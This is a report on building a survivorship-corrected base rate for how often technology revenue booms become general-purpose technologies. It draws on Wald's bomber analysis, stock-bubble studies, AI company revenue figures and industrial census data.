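# How often revenue booms become general-purpose technologies: building a base rate corrected for survivorship

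## Why famous successes cannot give the odds

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving and that makes many further inventions possible. Electricity and computers are the usual examples. When sales of a new technology soar, people often ask whether it will become one too. They are now asking this about AI, where revenues are growing very fast, and they point to railways, electricity and the internet as earlier booms that went on to change the whole economy.

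To estimate how often revenue booms end in a general-purpose technology, we need to count the booms that led to little as well as the famous successes. A revenue boom here means a rapid rise in the inflation-adjusted sales of one technology, not in its makers' share prices or in the money that investors put into it.

A figure of this kind is a base rate, the share of cases in a defined group that had a given outcome. If 200 restaurants open in a city in one year and 30 of them close within twelve months, the base rate of early closure is 15%. That is a sensible starting estimate for the next restaurant, before anything else is known about it. The 200 restaurants are the reference class. Choosing a reference class takes judgement because a new restaurant can belong to several groups with different base rates. Restaurants with first-time owners, for example, might close at twice the overall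 rate.

A base rate will also be wrong if failures are more likely than successes to be missing from the sample, an error called survivorship bias. A study of company profits that leaves out companies that have closed will make business look safer than it was. The danger is greater with technologies, because a product that sold very well for six years and then faded may leave little record except old trade figures.

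### What Wald worked out about bombers

The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, American officers plan to armour the fuselage of their bombers because returning planes have most of their damage there and little around the engines. The mathematician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because bombers hit there do not return.

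Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared this story with the surviving record and found "very little evidence for the best bits". The record consists mainly of Wald's own memoranda and two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, his colleague in the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University. Casselman softens the verdict in a postscript, because a later note by Wallis had come to light. In it, Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald had seen why this was a mistake. So there is a witness to the central disagreement, though he wrote decades afterwards, but none to the dramatic scene with the officers. Wallis came across the memoranda around 1980 in a box of loose papers, and the colleague who went through the box kept little else.

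*A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980), a posthumous reprint of eight memoranda from about 1943, is drier than the legend and more useful. It is almost entirely mathematics. Wald mentions armour near the end, where he notes that results of this sort "can be used as guides for locating protective armor". According to CNA, the research organisation that published the reprint, analysts later used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

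In one of Wald's invented missions, 359 of 400 bombers return: 240 without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald wants to find q, the chance that a plane survives a single hit. He assumes that only hits bring planes down and that each hit is as dangerous as the one before. The 68 planes that returned with one hit are then the survivors of 68/q planes that took one hit, the 29 with two hits are the survivors of 29/q², and so on. These larger groups must add up to 160, which is the 400 planes minus the 240 that returned without a hit. The only value of q between 0 and 1 that gives this total is about 0.85, so each hit had roughly a 15% chance of downing the plane.

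The same reasoning gives the danger of a hit on each part of the plane. In the example, the engines make up 26.9% of the exposed area but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes. If shots land in proportion to area, some engine hits are missing because the planes that took them did not return. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.193/0.269 gives a 61% chance of surviving an engine hit, so 39% of engine hits down the plane. The fuselage has more than its share of the hits on returning planes, and only 5% of hits there down the plane.

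Two features of this calculation matter for technologies. First, Wald knew how many planes had set out. Without the figure of 400, the damage reports from the 359 that returned would not show how many were lost. Second, he needed to know where shots tend to land, which he could not learn from the returning planes. He proves this with a plane that has just two areas. If every hit on the returning planes is in one area, the enemy may never hit the other, or every hit there may be fatal. The damage to the returning planes is consistent with both. Wald proposed working out the spread of hits from the enemy's guns, or firing dummy bullets and recording where they struck.

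A list of famous technologies includes only successes, usually with no record of how many technologies were tried. If every technology on the list once had a revenue boom, that would be equally consistent with booms being a strong sign of later importance and with booms being so common that almost any product of some size has one.

### Two percentages that sound alike

The central error is to confuse the share of general-purpose technologies that had a revenue boom with the share of booms that became general-purpose technologies. Suppose that, of 1,000 technologies in history, 80 had a revenue boom and ten became general-purpose technologies, and that eight of those ten had a boom. The first share would be 80%, and the second would be 10%.

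| Invented example | Became a general-purpose technology | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had a revenue boom | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Had no revenue boom | 2 | 918 | 920 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A new boom has a 10% chance of becoming a general-purpose technology, because only eight of the 80 technologies in the boom row did. Someone who starts from the famous technologies reads down the column headed "Became a general-purpose technology" instead, finds that eight in ten, or 80%, had a boom, and may mistake that figure for a new boom's chance of success.

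Eight of the ten general-purpose technologies boomed, but that 80% hardly limits the share of booms that succeed, which also depends on the total number of booms. If there were 16 booms, half of them succeeded, but if there were 400, only 2% did. To calculate the share, we need to know how many booms failed, and studying the successes more closely will not reveal that.

A boom is still useful evidence. In the example, a technology picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of the ten, compared with 10% for a technology with a boom and about 0.2% for one without. It is therefore reasonable to pay more attention to a technology because its sales are soaring. Expecting it to succeed is a mistake, because nine in ten technologies with booms did not become general-purpose technologies.

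A partial search for failures does not help much either. Suppose a researcher finds all eight successes, because they are in every history book, but only eight of the 72 failures. The success rate then looks like 50%. With 24 failures it is 25%, and with 36, half the total, it is still 18%, nearly double the true 10%. Wald's method suggests a correction. If the researcher knew that only one failed boom in nine leaves an easily found trace, each of the eight failures could count as nine, giving the full 72. As with the bombers, though, the one-in-nine figure has to come from outside the sample.

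### Five successes and the prospects of 5G

Serious research has this problem too. In *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023) looked for lessons about what 5G mobile networks might do for the British economy in five older technologies: Britain's railways, the penny post of 1840 (a cheap uniform charge for letters, prepaid by the sender), electricity, computer-controlled machine tools, and computers. All five are successes, and they write that their focus is "deliberately on the highest impacts".

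Studying famous successes is a good way to learn how successes unfold, and their histories show that the climb is not always smooth. Electricity started out as a substitute for gas and oil in lamps. Thomas Edison opened his supply business in New York in 1882, but in Britain industry and trams became important customers only around 1900, and the National Grid began operating in 1933. Computer-controlled machine tools grew out of a 1949 project and took several decades to reach most of the firms that could use them.

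Profits are a poor guide to a technology's importance. In the penny post's first year, the number of letters more than doubled, but the Post Office's net profits fell almost to zero and did not recover until the 1870s. Britain's railways went from almost no passengers in 1830 to 1.5 billion journeys a year in 1920, yet their returns were on average below the cost of capital for many years, and some lines never made a profit. Cave and colleagues nevertheless cite an estimate that by 1910 the railways were saving Britain resources worth as much as 27% of GDP, compared with having no railways. This upper figure depends heavily on assumptions about what people would have used instead.

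Such histories can help anyone deciding how long to wait before writing off a boom. Cave and colleagues say in their conclusion that they are also looking for the characteristics that might influence "the probability of it being high impact", but five successes cannot reveal those. The success rate in their sample is 100% because they chose only successes. They also did not check which of the five had a revenue boom, so the study does not even give a figure like the 80% in the invented example.

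The search for characteristics that predict success has the same weakness. Each of the five technologies depended on other inventions. Railways needed efficient steam engines and wrought-iron rails, and the post needed fast, accurate printing of stamps. If failed technologies depended on other inventions just as heavily, this characteristic is no help in estimating 5G's chances. The cases include no failures, so they cannot be used to check.

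Cave and colleagues recognise much of the difficulty. They warn that the order of past events does not prove what caused what, and that 5G need not follow the same path. They add in a footnote, drawing on work by the economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, that "even rapid deployment is no guarantee of success". A network that people adopt too slowly may never attract the further inventions that would make it matter. One that spreads quickly can also fail if each new version replaces the last before anyone has built much on it. Both kinds of failure are plausible, but we need to know how often they happen, and that would take a different kind of sample.

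Adding five failures to the five successes would let a researcher compare the two groups and see which characteristics set them apart, but it still would not give the odds of success. The success rate in the sample would be 50% only because the researcher chose equal numbers of each. To estimate the odds, a researcher has to select the cases before looking at how they ended.

### Five choices that every count must make

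So the count has to start with the booms. It still requires five decisions, and the invented example of eight successes among 80 booms shows roughly how much the result depends on them.

The entry rule determines which booms are included in the sample. It may use only what people could have known at the time, because considering a boom's later importance would favour successes. This requirement doesn't settle how strict the rule should be, which also affects the rate. A looser rule that admitted 80 more booms, all failures, would cut the rate from 10% to 5%.

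The cases also have to come from some list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If that list is a history of great inventions, most of the failures are missing before the entry rule is applied, which reintroduces survivorship bias.

The rate also depends on the definition of success. Many people would hesitate to put the penny post in the same class as electricity, and a stricter judge who accepted only five of the eight successes would get a rate of about 6%.

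The definition of success also needs an outcome window, which is the number of years after entry within which a boom must succeed to count. Someone judging British electricity in 1892, ten years after Edison opened for business in New York, would have seen little more than a rival to the gas lamp. A very long window avoids judging too early, but it leaves recent booms unclassified.

The last problem is how to count those recent booms. A boom that has neither clearly succeeded nor clearly failed by the time of the count is undecided, or "censored" in statistical terms. Suppose that 20 of the 72 booms in the "did not" column are too young to judge. Treating them as failures keeps the rate at 10%, and leaving them out raises it to 13%. If all 20 eventually succeeded, the rate would be 35%.

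## What counts as a revenue boom

Under this report's working definition, a technology has a revenue boom if its inflation-adjusted sales in a country at least triple within five years and reach at least 0.01% of that country's GDP, which is about $3 billion in the United States today. A technology enters the sample once, in the first year it meets both conditions.

The two thresholds are judgements, and someone else could reasonably choose others. To apply them, we first need to decide what counts as one technology and what counts as a sale.

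### One boom or three

A researcher could count booms by company, product, industry or technology. Company records are the easiest to find, but counting companies gives extra weight to technologies with many sellers. Suppose two technologies boom, one with nine fast-growing sellers and the other with one, and only the first becomes a general-purpose technology. The success rate is 50% if the researcher counts technologies, but 90% if they count companies.

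Counting products also inflates the sample because companies can sell one technology in many forms. OpenAI started selling advertising in ChatGPT in 2026 and later said the business had reached $3 billion in annualised revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. If we counted products, the advertising would nearly qualify as a separate boom, even though it is only another way of earning money from the technology behind ChatGPT.

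Measuring revenue by industry can miss a boom. An industry's total includes both old and new goods, so it may barely change when a new technology displaces an older one. As electric lamps replaced gas lamps, total spending on lighting could have grown slowly while sales of electric light soared.

That leaves technologies, which are the subject of the question, but it isn't obvious where one technology ends and another begins. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) compares how long inventions took to reach 100 million users: 75 years for the telephone, 16 for mobile phones, seven for the internet and two months for ChatGPT. The list also includes Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which people reach through the internet. Including them is fine when comparing speed, but in a base rate it would count the internet's success several times.

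Personal computers, the internet and smartphones raise the same problem. Suppose they are three of the eight successes in the invented example of 80 booms. Treating them as a single boom in computing leaves six successes among 78 booms, a rate of just under 8% instead of 10%. Merging failures can change the rate more because there are so many of them. If combining related products cut the 72 failures to 36, the rate would rise to 18%. Merging failures is tempting because the forgotten technologies are hard to tell apart, while each famous one has its own histories and museums.

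It is reasonable to count two technologies separately if customers paid for them separately and each needed its own equipment, materials or network. Personal computers, internet access and smartphones are then three candidates, though each still has to pass the entry rule. AI chatbots and coding agents count as one because they run on the same models in the same data centres. The outcomes for personal computers, internet access and smartphones are not independent, since smartphones would have been far less useful without the internet, so it is worth calculating the rate again with the three combined.

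### Share prices, investment and run rates

Share prices and investment both rise when people expect future sales, so a rule based on either would include technologies that investors believed in but few customers bought. Share prices can also move even when sales have not changed. Hindustan Times' *The AI boom is threatened by an epidemic of unreliable numbers* describes how technology shares fell in October 2026 after a report put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $50 billion, compared with $70 billion in an earlier report. The shares rose when investors blamed the journalists, then fell again after the head of the chipmaker Broadcom compared markets to a casino.

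Investment is steadier, but it can also far exceed demand. Mauboussin and Callahan give the example of telecoms companies in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which built more network capacity than they could sell. Some went bankrupt. For AI, researchers at Goldman Sachs estimate that sales would have to reach about $1 trillion a year for cloud companies to earn a 10–20% return on this year's and next year's data centres, and for AI developers to earn a 30% margin. That is what investors need, and customers have so far paid much less.

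The best measure is booked sales, the revenue that a company records in its accounts for what it delivered in a given period. Young technology companies prefer to publish a run rate, which is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. In a fast-growing business, the run rate is much higher than booked sales. If a product sells $100 million in January and its sales grow by 20% a month, it sells $743 million in December. Its run rate is then $8.9 billion, while its booked sales for the year are about $4 billion.

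OpenAI's figures for September 2026 show how wide the range can be. The company booked about $10 billion in the third quarter, or $40 billion at a yearly rate, but its run rate for September was $50 billion, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue US$20 billion less than previously signalled* attributes a higher figure, about $70 billion, to investors who wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. Anthropic counts the full value of sales that cloud companies make on its behalf. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI excludes such sales or counts only its own share, but Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* also traces the gap to partners' gross revenue. Most of these figures come from unnamed sources or leaked documents, though in a November interview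 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, publicly gave a figure close to $50 billion for the end of the quarter, as Hindustan Times reports.

Comparing a run rate with annual sales can overstate growth. Semafor's *Why OpenAI’s slowdown isn’t as bad as it looks* gives the company's 2025 revenue as $21 billion, apparently a run rate, whereas Mauboussin and Callahan put expected sales for the year at about $13 billion. The first figure is nearly six times 2024 sales of $3.7 billion, while expected annual sales are about three and a half times that amount.

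Using a run rate also means assuming that customers will keep buying at the latest pace. That is reasonable for annual subscriptions, but 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The former analyst Henry Blodget calculated that the company's monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Over a year, monthly growth of 88% would multiply sales nearly two thousandfold, while 4% would raise them by 60%.

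A simpler reason to prefer booked sales for a historical comparison is that old trade records mostly give yearly totals. Judging AI by its best month and earlier technologies by their whole year would make AI's boom look larger than it was.

### Counting each payment once

Adding up booked sales can still count the same money more than once. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI subscription. The AI company spends $55 of it to rent computers from a cloud company, which spends $25 of that on chips. The three companies' sales add up to $180, although the customer paid only $100.

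The overlap in the real industry is large. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that Anthropic had sales of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure. If all that spending had gone to cloud companies, adding their sales to Anthropic to Anthropic's own sales would have given more than $25 billion. Some of the spending pays for other things, such as energy and equipment leases.

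When an AI company spends more on computing than it earns, investors make up the difference, and their money appears in the cloud companies' sales. Sometimes the investor is also the cloud company. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing. A count that included cloud and chip sales would therefore include investment, which the rule excludes.

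The revenue total should include what users pay for the technology, with each sale counted once. If a business buys Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, that means counting the full price the business pays and excluding Amazon's own record of the sale. Anthropic's reporting method suits this purpose better than OpenAI's, though it is a worse measure of how much money the company keeps.

The remedy is hard to apply to Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft reported a run rate of $37 billion for its AI business in April 2026, and Amazon reported $25 billion for its own in July. Outsiders can't tell how much of either figure comes from sales to ordinary users and how much from computing rented to AI companies. Leaving both out avoids double counting but misses some real AI sales, so a total for OpenAI and Anthropic alone is a cautious estimate.

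### Growth, size and duration

Tripling in five years requires growth of about 25% a year. The rule corrects for inflation because rising prices can produce much of that growth. If prices rise by 7% a year over those five years, sales that triple in money terms only slightly more than double in real terms. To pass, they would have to more than quadruple in money terms.

This correction uses the general price level, so it does not remove changes in the price of the technology itself. Cheniere Energy, an American natural gas company, took in $16 billion in 2021 and $33 billion in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Falling prices can hold revenue down even as use grows. Britons sent many more letters under the penny post, but postage was so cheap that postal revenue may never have boomed. Some general-purpose technologies will fail the entry rule for this reason. They do not belong in the calculation,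 which covers only what became of the technologies that did boom.

The definition needs a size condition as well as a growth condition, because a product whose sales rise from $1 million to $3 million has also tripled. A wholly new technology that meets the size condition will almost always meet the growth condition too, since anything that goes from zero to $3 billion within five years has grown fast enough. The growth condition matters more for older technologies, because it excludes those that have merely grown along with the economy.

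Whether revenue growth counts as a boom can also depend on when the five years begin. *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth*, published in October 2025 by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nvidia's sales took eight years to grow from $10 billion to $100 billion, but almost all the growth came in two years near the end, from a base of about $28 billion. To avoid missing such a burst, the working rule looks at every period of up to five years.

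A revenue boom counts even if sales later fall. The drug company Gilead Sciences' revenue rose from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 because of a new hepatitis C treatment, then leveled off and fell within two years. Requiring five more good years would exclude cases like this one and most fads, but the entry rule may use only what people knew at the time.

### Why the size line moves with GDP

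A fixed threshold of $3 billion, even adjusted for inflation, would be much harder for older technologies to reach, because the economies that bought them were smaller. That amount is about 0.01% of American GDP today, but in an economy a tenth the size, the same share is $300 million. Epoch AI makes a similar point in a footnote, that companies can reach $100 billion in sales more easily as GDP grows. A fixed threshold would fill the sample with recent booms, which are the most likely to involve technologies that we can't yet classify as general-purpose or not.

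Expressing sales as a percentage of GDP only compares the size of a technology with the size of the economy. Sales are not strictly a share of GDP, because GDP leaves out the goods and services that businesses use up in producing others. A fair comparison would also count only sales made in the country whose GDP is used, but the published figures for AI companies include sales to customers abroad.

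AI still qualifies easily, entering the sample in 2024 or 2025. In 2024, OpenAI's revenue of $3.7 billion and Anthropic's of $386 million totaled about $4.1 billion, which would be enough if roughly three-quarters of it came from American customers. In 2025 their combined revenue was about $17.6 billion, including the $4.59 billion that Anthropic reported in its prospectus, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

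A strict version of the rule sets the minimum size at 0.1% of GDP, or about $30 billion in the United States. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales for 2025 fall well short of this. But Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. With a full year's sales from both companies, AI probably passes the strict threshold in 2026 even when sales to foreign customers are excluded.

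The strict line would exclude many products that few people would expect to transform an economy. For example, Gilead's extra $14 billion in revenue in 2014 would be above the working line but below the strict one, which was roughly $17 billion for the American economy that year. A researcher could reasonably leave medicines out of the reference class, provided they exclude all medicines and decide to do so before looking at how any of them fared. Removing only the drugs whose sales later fell would reintroduce survivorship bias.

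Suppose that 20 of the 80 hypothetical booms pass the strict rule, including seven of the eight successes. The success rate then rises from 10% to 35%. Larger booms may well have better prospects, which would explain part of the increase. But a technology with sales worth 0.1% of GDP may already have spread through much of the economy, which is part of the definition of success. The strict rule would then select technologies that had already nearly succeeded. It would also admit them later, when an estimate is less useful, and leave only 20 cases from which to calculate it. The lower threshold is therefore the better main rule, with the strict one used to check how much the estimate depends on size.

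### What company records show

The two most relevant counts of fast sales growth concern companies, and both start from OpenAI's forecasts. In autumn 2025, OpenAI projected that its sales would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year for five years. Mauboussin and Callahan looked at American public companies between 1950 and 2024 that began a five-year period with sales of $2–5 billion in 2024 dollars. They found 18,897 such periods from 2,229 companies. Sales grew by an average of 7.0% a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points, and no company grew by 108% a year over any of these periods.

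They repeated the exercise for OpenAI's forecast of $200 billion in revenue in 2030 and for Oracle's forecast that its cloud sales would rise from $10 billion to $166 billion in five years.

| Forecast | Yearly growth needed | Starting sales of the comparison companies | Firm-periods | Companies that grew this fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2024–2029 | 108% | $2–5 billion | 18,897 | 0 |
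| OpenAI, 2025–2030 | 72.7% | $10–15 billion | almost 3,700 | 0 |
| OpenAI, 2025–2030, wider group | 72.7% | $6.5 billion or more | more than 16,400 | 0 |
| Oracle's cloud business, 2025–2030 | 75% | $8–12 billion | 4,385 | 0 |

OpenAI's first forecast is about 9.5 standard deviations above the average, which would be nearly impossible if growth rates followed a bell curve. Mauboussin and Callahan point out that they do not. About one company in a thousand grew by 55–60% a year, where a bell curve would predict practically none. They put the starting probability of OpenAI's forecast at less than 0.1%, after a standard adjustment for a count of zero.

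The sample contains less independent information than its size of 18,897 suggests, because each company appears between eight and nine times on average and many of the periods must overlap. The 7.0% also probably describes only survivors, since a company that went bankrupt or was acquired partway through has no five-year growth rate. Neither problem makes the forecast much more plausible, and including the companies that disappeared would, if anything, lower the average.

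Mauboussin and Callahan treat their figure as a starting point and give reasons to raise it. ChatGPT gained users unusually fast, although many of them pay nothing, and OpenAI's expected 2025 sales implied growth of about 250% in one year. Oracle already had signed contracts for much of its future business. The unit of comparison matters in Oracle's case, because its cloud business was 17% of its sales but is compared with whole companies. OpenAI is also one of Oracle's major customers, so the two forecasts are not independent, and adding them together would count some of the same money twice.

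Their growth rates are not adjusted for inflation, which was one of the objections readers raised. Morgan Stanley's follow-up, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (May 2026), addresses inflation, the choice of reference class and whether groundbreaking technologies need separate treatment. It still concludes that the forecasts are highly improbable by historical standards, though past results do not prove them unachievable. It adds, in OpenAI's favour, that businesses built on software and other intangible assets have shown they can grow fast. But there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, and the historical record already includes companies that sold such technologies, which weakens the objection that AI is too new for the comparison. Most of the fastest-growing companies also grew by buying others, so growth that fast from a company's own sales has been even rarer.

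Mauboussin and Callahan work for Counterpoint Global, an investment team at Morgan Stanley, and the follow-up carries a notice that it is "not impartial". Morgan Stanley is also a lead bank in Anthropic's share sale, which gives it an interest in a competitor of OpenAI. However, the counts come from Compustat, a standard commercial database, so other researchers with access can check them.

Epoch AI asked a narrower question, using a later milestone. It looked for any company that had grown from about $10 billion in sales to $100 billion in three years, as OpenAI hoped to do by 2028, and found none. Over the past fifty years, seven American companies had grown that much within about a decade. Tesla and Meta took seven years, Nvidia, Apple and Amazon eight, Walmart nine and Google ten. Outside the United States, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, took five. Epoch AI excluded growth that came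 mainly from mergers, which makes the comparison cleaner.

Its search was less systematic, though. The author had no full database of company sales, so he relied largely on asking three AI models, made spot checks by hand, and invited readers to send in cases he had missed. The seven companies were also chosen because they reached $100 billion, so they show how long successful companies took to get there but not how many others stalled before that point.

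Epoch AI's other list is more useful for estimating a base rate because it selects companies by their revenue boom. Over fifty years, four American companies grew from less than $1 billion in sales to more than $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, Cheniere Energy and the vaccine maker Moderna. Only Google later reached $100 billion. Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the list still measures the size of companies rather than whether their technologies became general-purpose.

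### When a technology outlasts its first sellers

Even a perfect record of company growth wouldn't show how often technologies become general-purpose. It can help an investor judge whether OpenAI will reach its sales target, but a technology can spread through the economy while the companies that first sold it decline. Smith (2026), in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, gives the examples of Yahoo, which led the early internet, and of BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia, which lost the smartphone market to others. Similarly, cars remained just as important after Studebaker stopped making them.

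Suppose that yearly sales at the first company to sell a technology fall from $10 billion to $2 billion, while its rivals' sales grow from $1 billion to $40 billion. The company has lost four-fifths of its business, but total sales of the technology have almost quadrupled. A milder version of this may be happening in AI, since OpenAI has fallen behind its own targets and Anthropic has overtaken it.

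A company can also grow without any new technology spreading. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to compete for advertising and shopping revenue that now goes to Google, Amazon and Meta. Winning some of it would bring OpenAI closer to its forecast, but if advertisers spent no more than before, much of the gain would be a transfer between companies. And a company can earn a lot from a technology used in only one part of the economy, as Gilead did with its hepatitis drug.

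Company growth rates therefore cannot substitute for the missing base rate, but they help set the entry rule. Tripling revenue in five years is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average in Mauboussin and Callahan's main sample, before any correction for inflation. That is unusual but not extremely rare. A rule requiring companies already OpenAI's size to match its projected growth of 108% a year would have admitted none of them in 75 years.

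## Where to find the booms that were forgotten

The sampling frame, the list from which a researcher draws cases, has to include the forgotten booms before the entry rule can admit them.

When judging a list, it helps to ask whether its compilers knew how the technologies would turn out. The publisher of a 1925 trade directory couldn't foresee which products would disappear by 1935, so the directory includes them. A history of great inventions written in 1985 leaves most of them out.

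### Lists made in hindsight

The most careful studies of technology booms rely on lists made in hindsight. These studies cover bubbles in share prices rather than sales, but choosing cases poses the same problem for both.

In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) studied 58 major innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970 to learn why some new technologies set off stock market bubbles and others do not. The innovations came from research on long waves, which are decades-long swings in economic growth that some economists trace to clusters of important inventions.

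Goldfarb and Kirsch's sample includes technologies that had no bubble, so they could check whether a supposed cause of bubbles was also present where none formed. The five successes in the 5G study did not allow this comparison.

Goldfarb and Kirsch read newspapers and histories for each technology and followed share prices where they could. They compared four technologies in detail and found a boom and bust in radio, weaker ones in television and the telephone, and none in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health. They concluded that four conditions make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how companies will profit, listed companies that depend on the one technology, a persuasive story about its future, and many inexperienced investors. They then tested this theory on 30 more recent technologies, including personal computers, the internet and keyhole surgery, because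 a theory can fit the cases that inspired it too closely.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It found that the share prices of the companies behind them rose rapidly and later fell in 73% of cases, or about 37. These bubbles were larger for more radical innovations and for those that attracted more public attention. Shareholders who held their shares throughout a bubble still earned unusually good returns on average.

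The 73% is the share of major innovations that had a bubble, not the chance that a new bubble will lead to something important. It corresponds to the 80% in the invented example of 1,000 technologies. Both studies cover technologies with and without bubbles, but only successful ones, so they do not show how many bubbles formed around technologies that came to little. The good returns have the same limitation, because they describe innovations that turned out to matter, and an investor in the middle of a bubble does not know whether this one will.

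What counts as "major" can also change. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), an earlier version of the study by Sorescu and colleagues, listed only 16 "epochal" innovations. Goldfarb and Kirsch use a looser standard and discuss the automatic watch and the Wankel rotary engine, which few people would call general-purpose technologies. A researcher could therefore find some failures in lists like these, but only those that historians still considered worth recording, which are probably a small and unusual minority of all failures.

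Even a complete list of bubbles would be a poor substitute for a list of revenue booms. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare the arrival of Charles Brush's electric arc lamps in Cleveland and London. In Cleveland, wealthy local businessmen provided the money and rarely traded their shares, and no bubble formed. In London, where small investors could buy shares and pay up to two weeks later, the shares of electric companies soared and then fell in 1882. A list of bubbles would therefore include arc lighting in Britain but not in the United States, whatever its sales were.

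Old share prices are also hard to find. For the telephone, Goldfarb and Kirsch had to reconstruct an index from Boston newspapers, and it starts in October 1881, after some of the most dramatic price changes. In 1879, shares in Bell's telephone company with a face value of $100 sold for $50, and within months the last of them sold for $600.

### One rule for every industry

Research on share prices offers a good model for selecting cases. The economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense, has said that he wants "a systematic way of identifying them". In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017) responded by applying one rule to 48 American industries, month by month, from 1928 to 2012, rather than starting with known bubbles.

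An industry qualified if its shares had returned at least 100% over the previous two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Its shares also needed a return of at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. An industry that qualified could not qualify again for two years.

The rule picked out 40 run-ups in share prices. In 21 of them, prices fell by at least 40% within two years, which Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. Across all 40, the average return over the next two years was about zero, both in absolute terms and compared with the market.

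Famous bubbles would give a different impression, because historical accounts mostly describe booms that burst. Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978, then rose by over 65% a year on average for another three years. Few people remember this boom because it didn't end in a crash. People tend to forget share-price booms that kept going and technology booms that faded, but a rule applied to every industry finds both.

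The choice of companies also matters. Greenwood and colleagues used all ordinary American shares in CRSP, the standard academic database, which keeps the records of companies that later went bankrupt or were taken over. The study also covers newly listed companies, which are often important in a bubble.

They then tested how much their results depended on the threshold and repeated the analysis abroad, where they found 107 run-ups in 31 countries using the 100% rule.

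| Minimum return over two years | Share that crashed, United States | Share that crashed, other countries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

Reporting only one row of this table could make crashes look either unusual or nearly certain, so a count of revenue booms should give the success rate under several entry rules. Only 15 American run-ups meet the highest threshold, so the 80% is much less certain than the 53%. The foreign results are reassuring, but they are not wholly independent because many countries had run-ups in the same industries at the same time.

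Greenwood and colleagues had to decide what counts as one boom in the late 1990s. Using their rule, they found four run-ups, in software, computer hardware, electronic equipment, and measuring and control equipment, all of which belonged to the dot-com bubble. They kept the four separate because merging them would have required hindsight, but they allowed for run-ups in the same year being related when they calculated the uncertainty in their results. The same approach would work for personal computers, the internet and smartphones.

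Goldfarb and Kirsch's data can't supply the list we need. Many important technologies grew up in private companies or as small parts of large ones, so no share price tracked their success closely. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no boom and bust in lasers or polyester. A crash is also the wrong outcome to measure, because a technology can keep spreading after share prices collapse. They report that shares in the Radio Corporation of America fell from $568 in 1929 to $15 in 1932, but radio went on spreading. A count of revenue booms should use their method of applying one rule to every case in the records, but apply it to sales.

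### What factories reported

The closest equivalent for sales is an industrial census, in which a government asks manufacturers what they made and how much they sold it for. The United States has taken one since the nineteenth century, at first every ten years and now every five. The results cover individual products as well as whole industries. The old volumes still list products that later disappeared, which makes them one of the best places to look for forgotten booms.

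Early censuses can reveal rapid growth despite the long gaps between them. Suppose a product's real sales rise from $2 million at one census to $24 million at the next, ten years later. If sales had less than tripled in each half of the decade, they would have risen less than ninefold overall. Because they rose twelvefold, they must have at least tripled in at least one half, which meets the working rule's requirement for growth.

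Smaller increases are harder to interpret. A product whose sales quadrupled over the decade may have tripled within five years, or it may have grown steadily by about 15% a year and never qualified as a boom. If sales soared and collapsed between two censuses, neither census will show the boom. Booms missed this way are mostly short and likely to be failures, so omitting them probably inflates the success rate.

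For the period since 1958, a researcher can begin with the NBER-CES Manufacturing Industry Database, from the National Bureau of Economic Research and the Census Bureau's Center for Economic Studies. It gives yearly figures for several hundred American manufacturing industries, including the value of their shipments. A few lines of code would find every industry whose shipments tripled in value within five years.

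The industries are broad, though, and a booming product can disappear into the total for a slow-growing industry. Statisticians usually give a product its own category only after it has become important, and until then they record it with similar goods or under "not elsewhere classified". A product that boomed and faded quickly may never get one, and missing half the failures in the invented example nearly doubled the success rate. The database makes this worse by sorting the whole period by a later classification to keep industries comparable over time. The product tables in the original census volumes take longer to search but are less affected by these problems.

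A manufacturing census also leaves out services. It covers sales of telephones but not telephone calls, and it would cover AI chips but not chatbot subscriptions. This is a serious gap for a count meant to inform expectations about AI, because the most relevant comparisons include software and communications.

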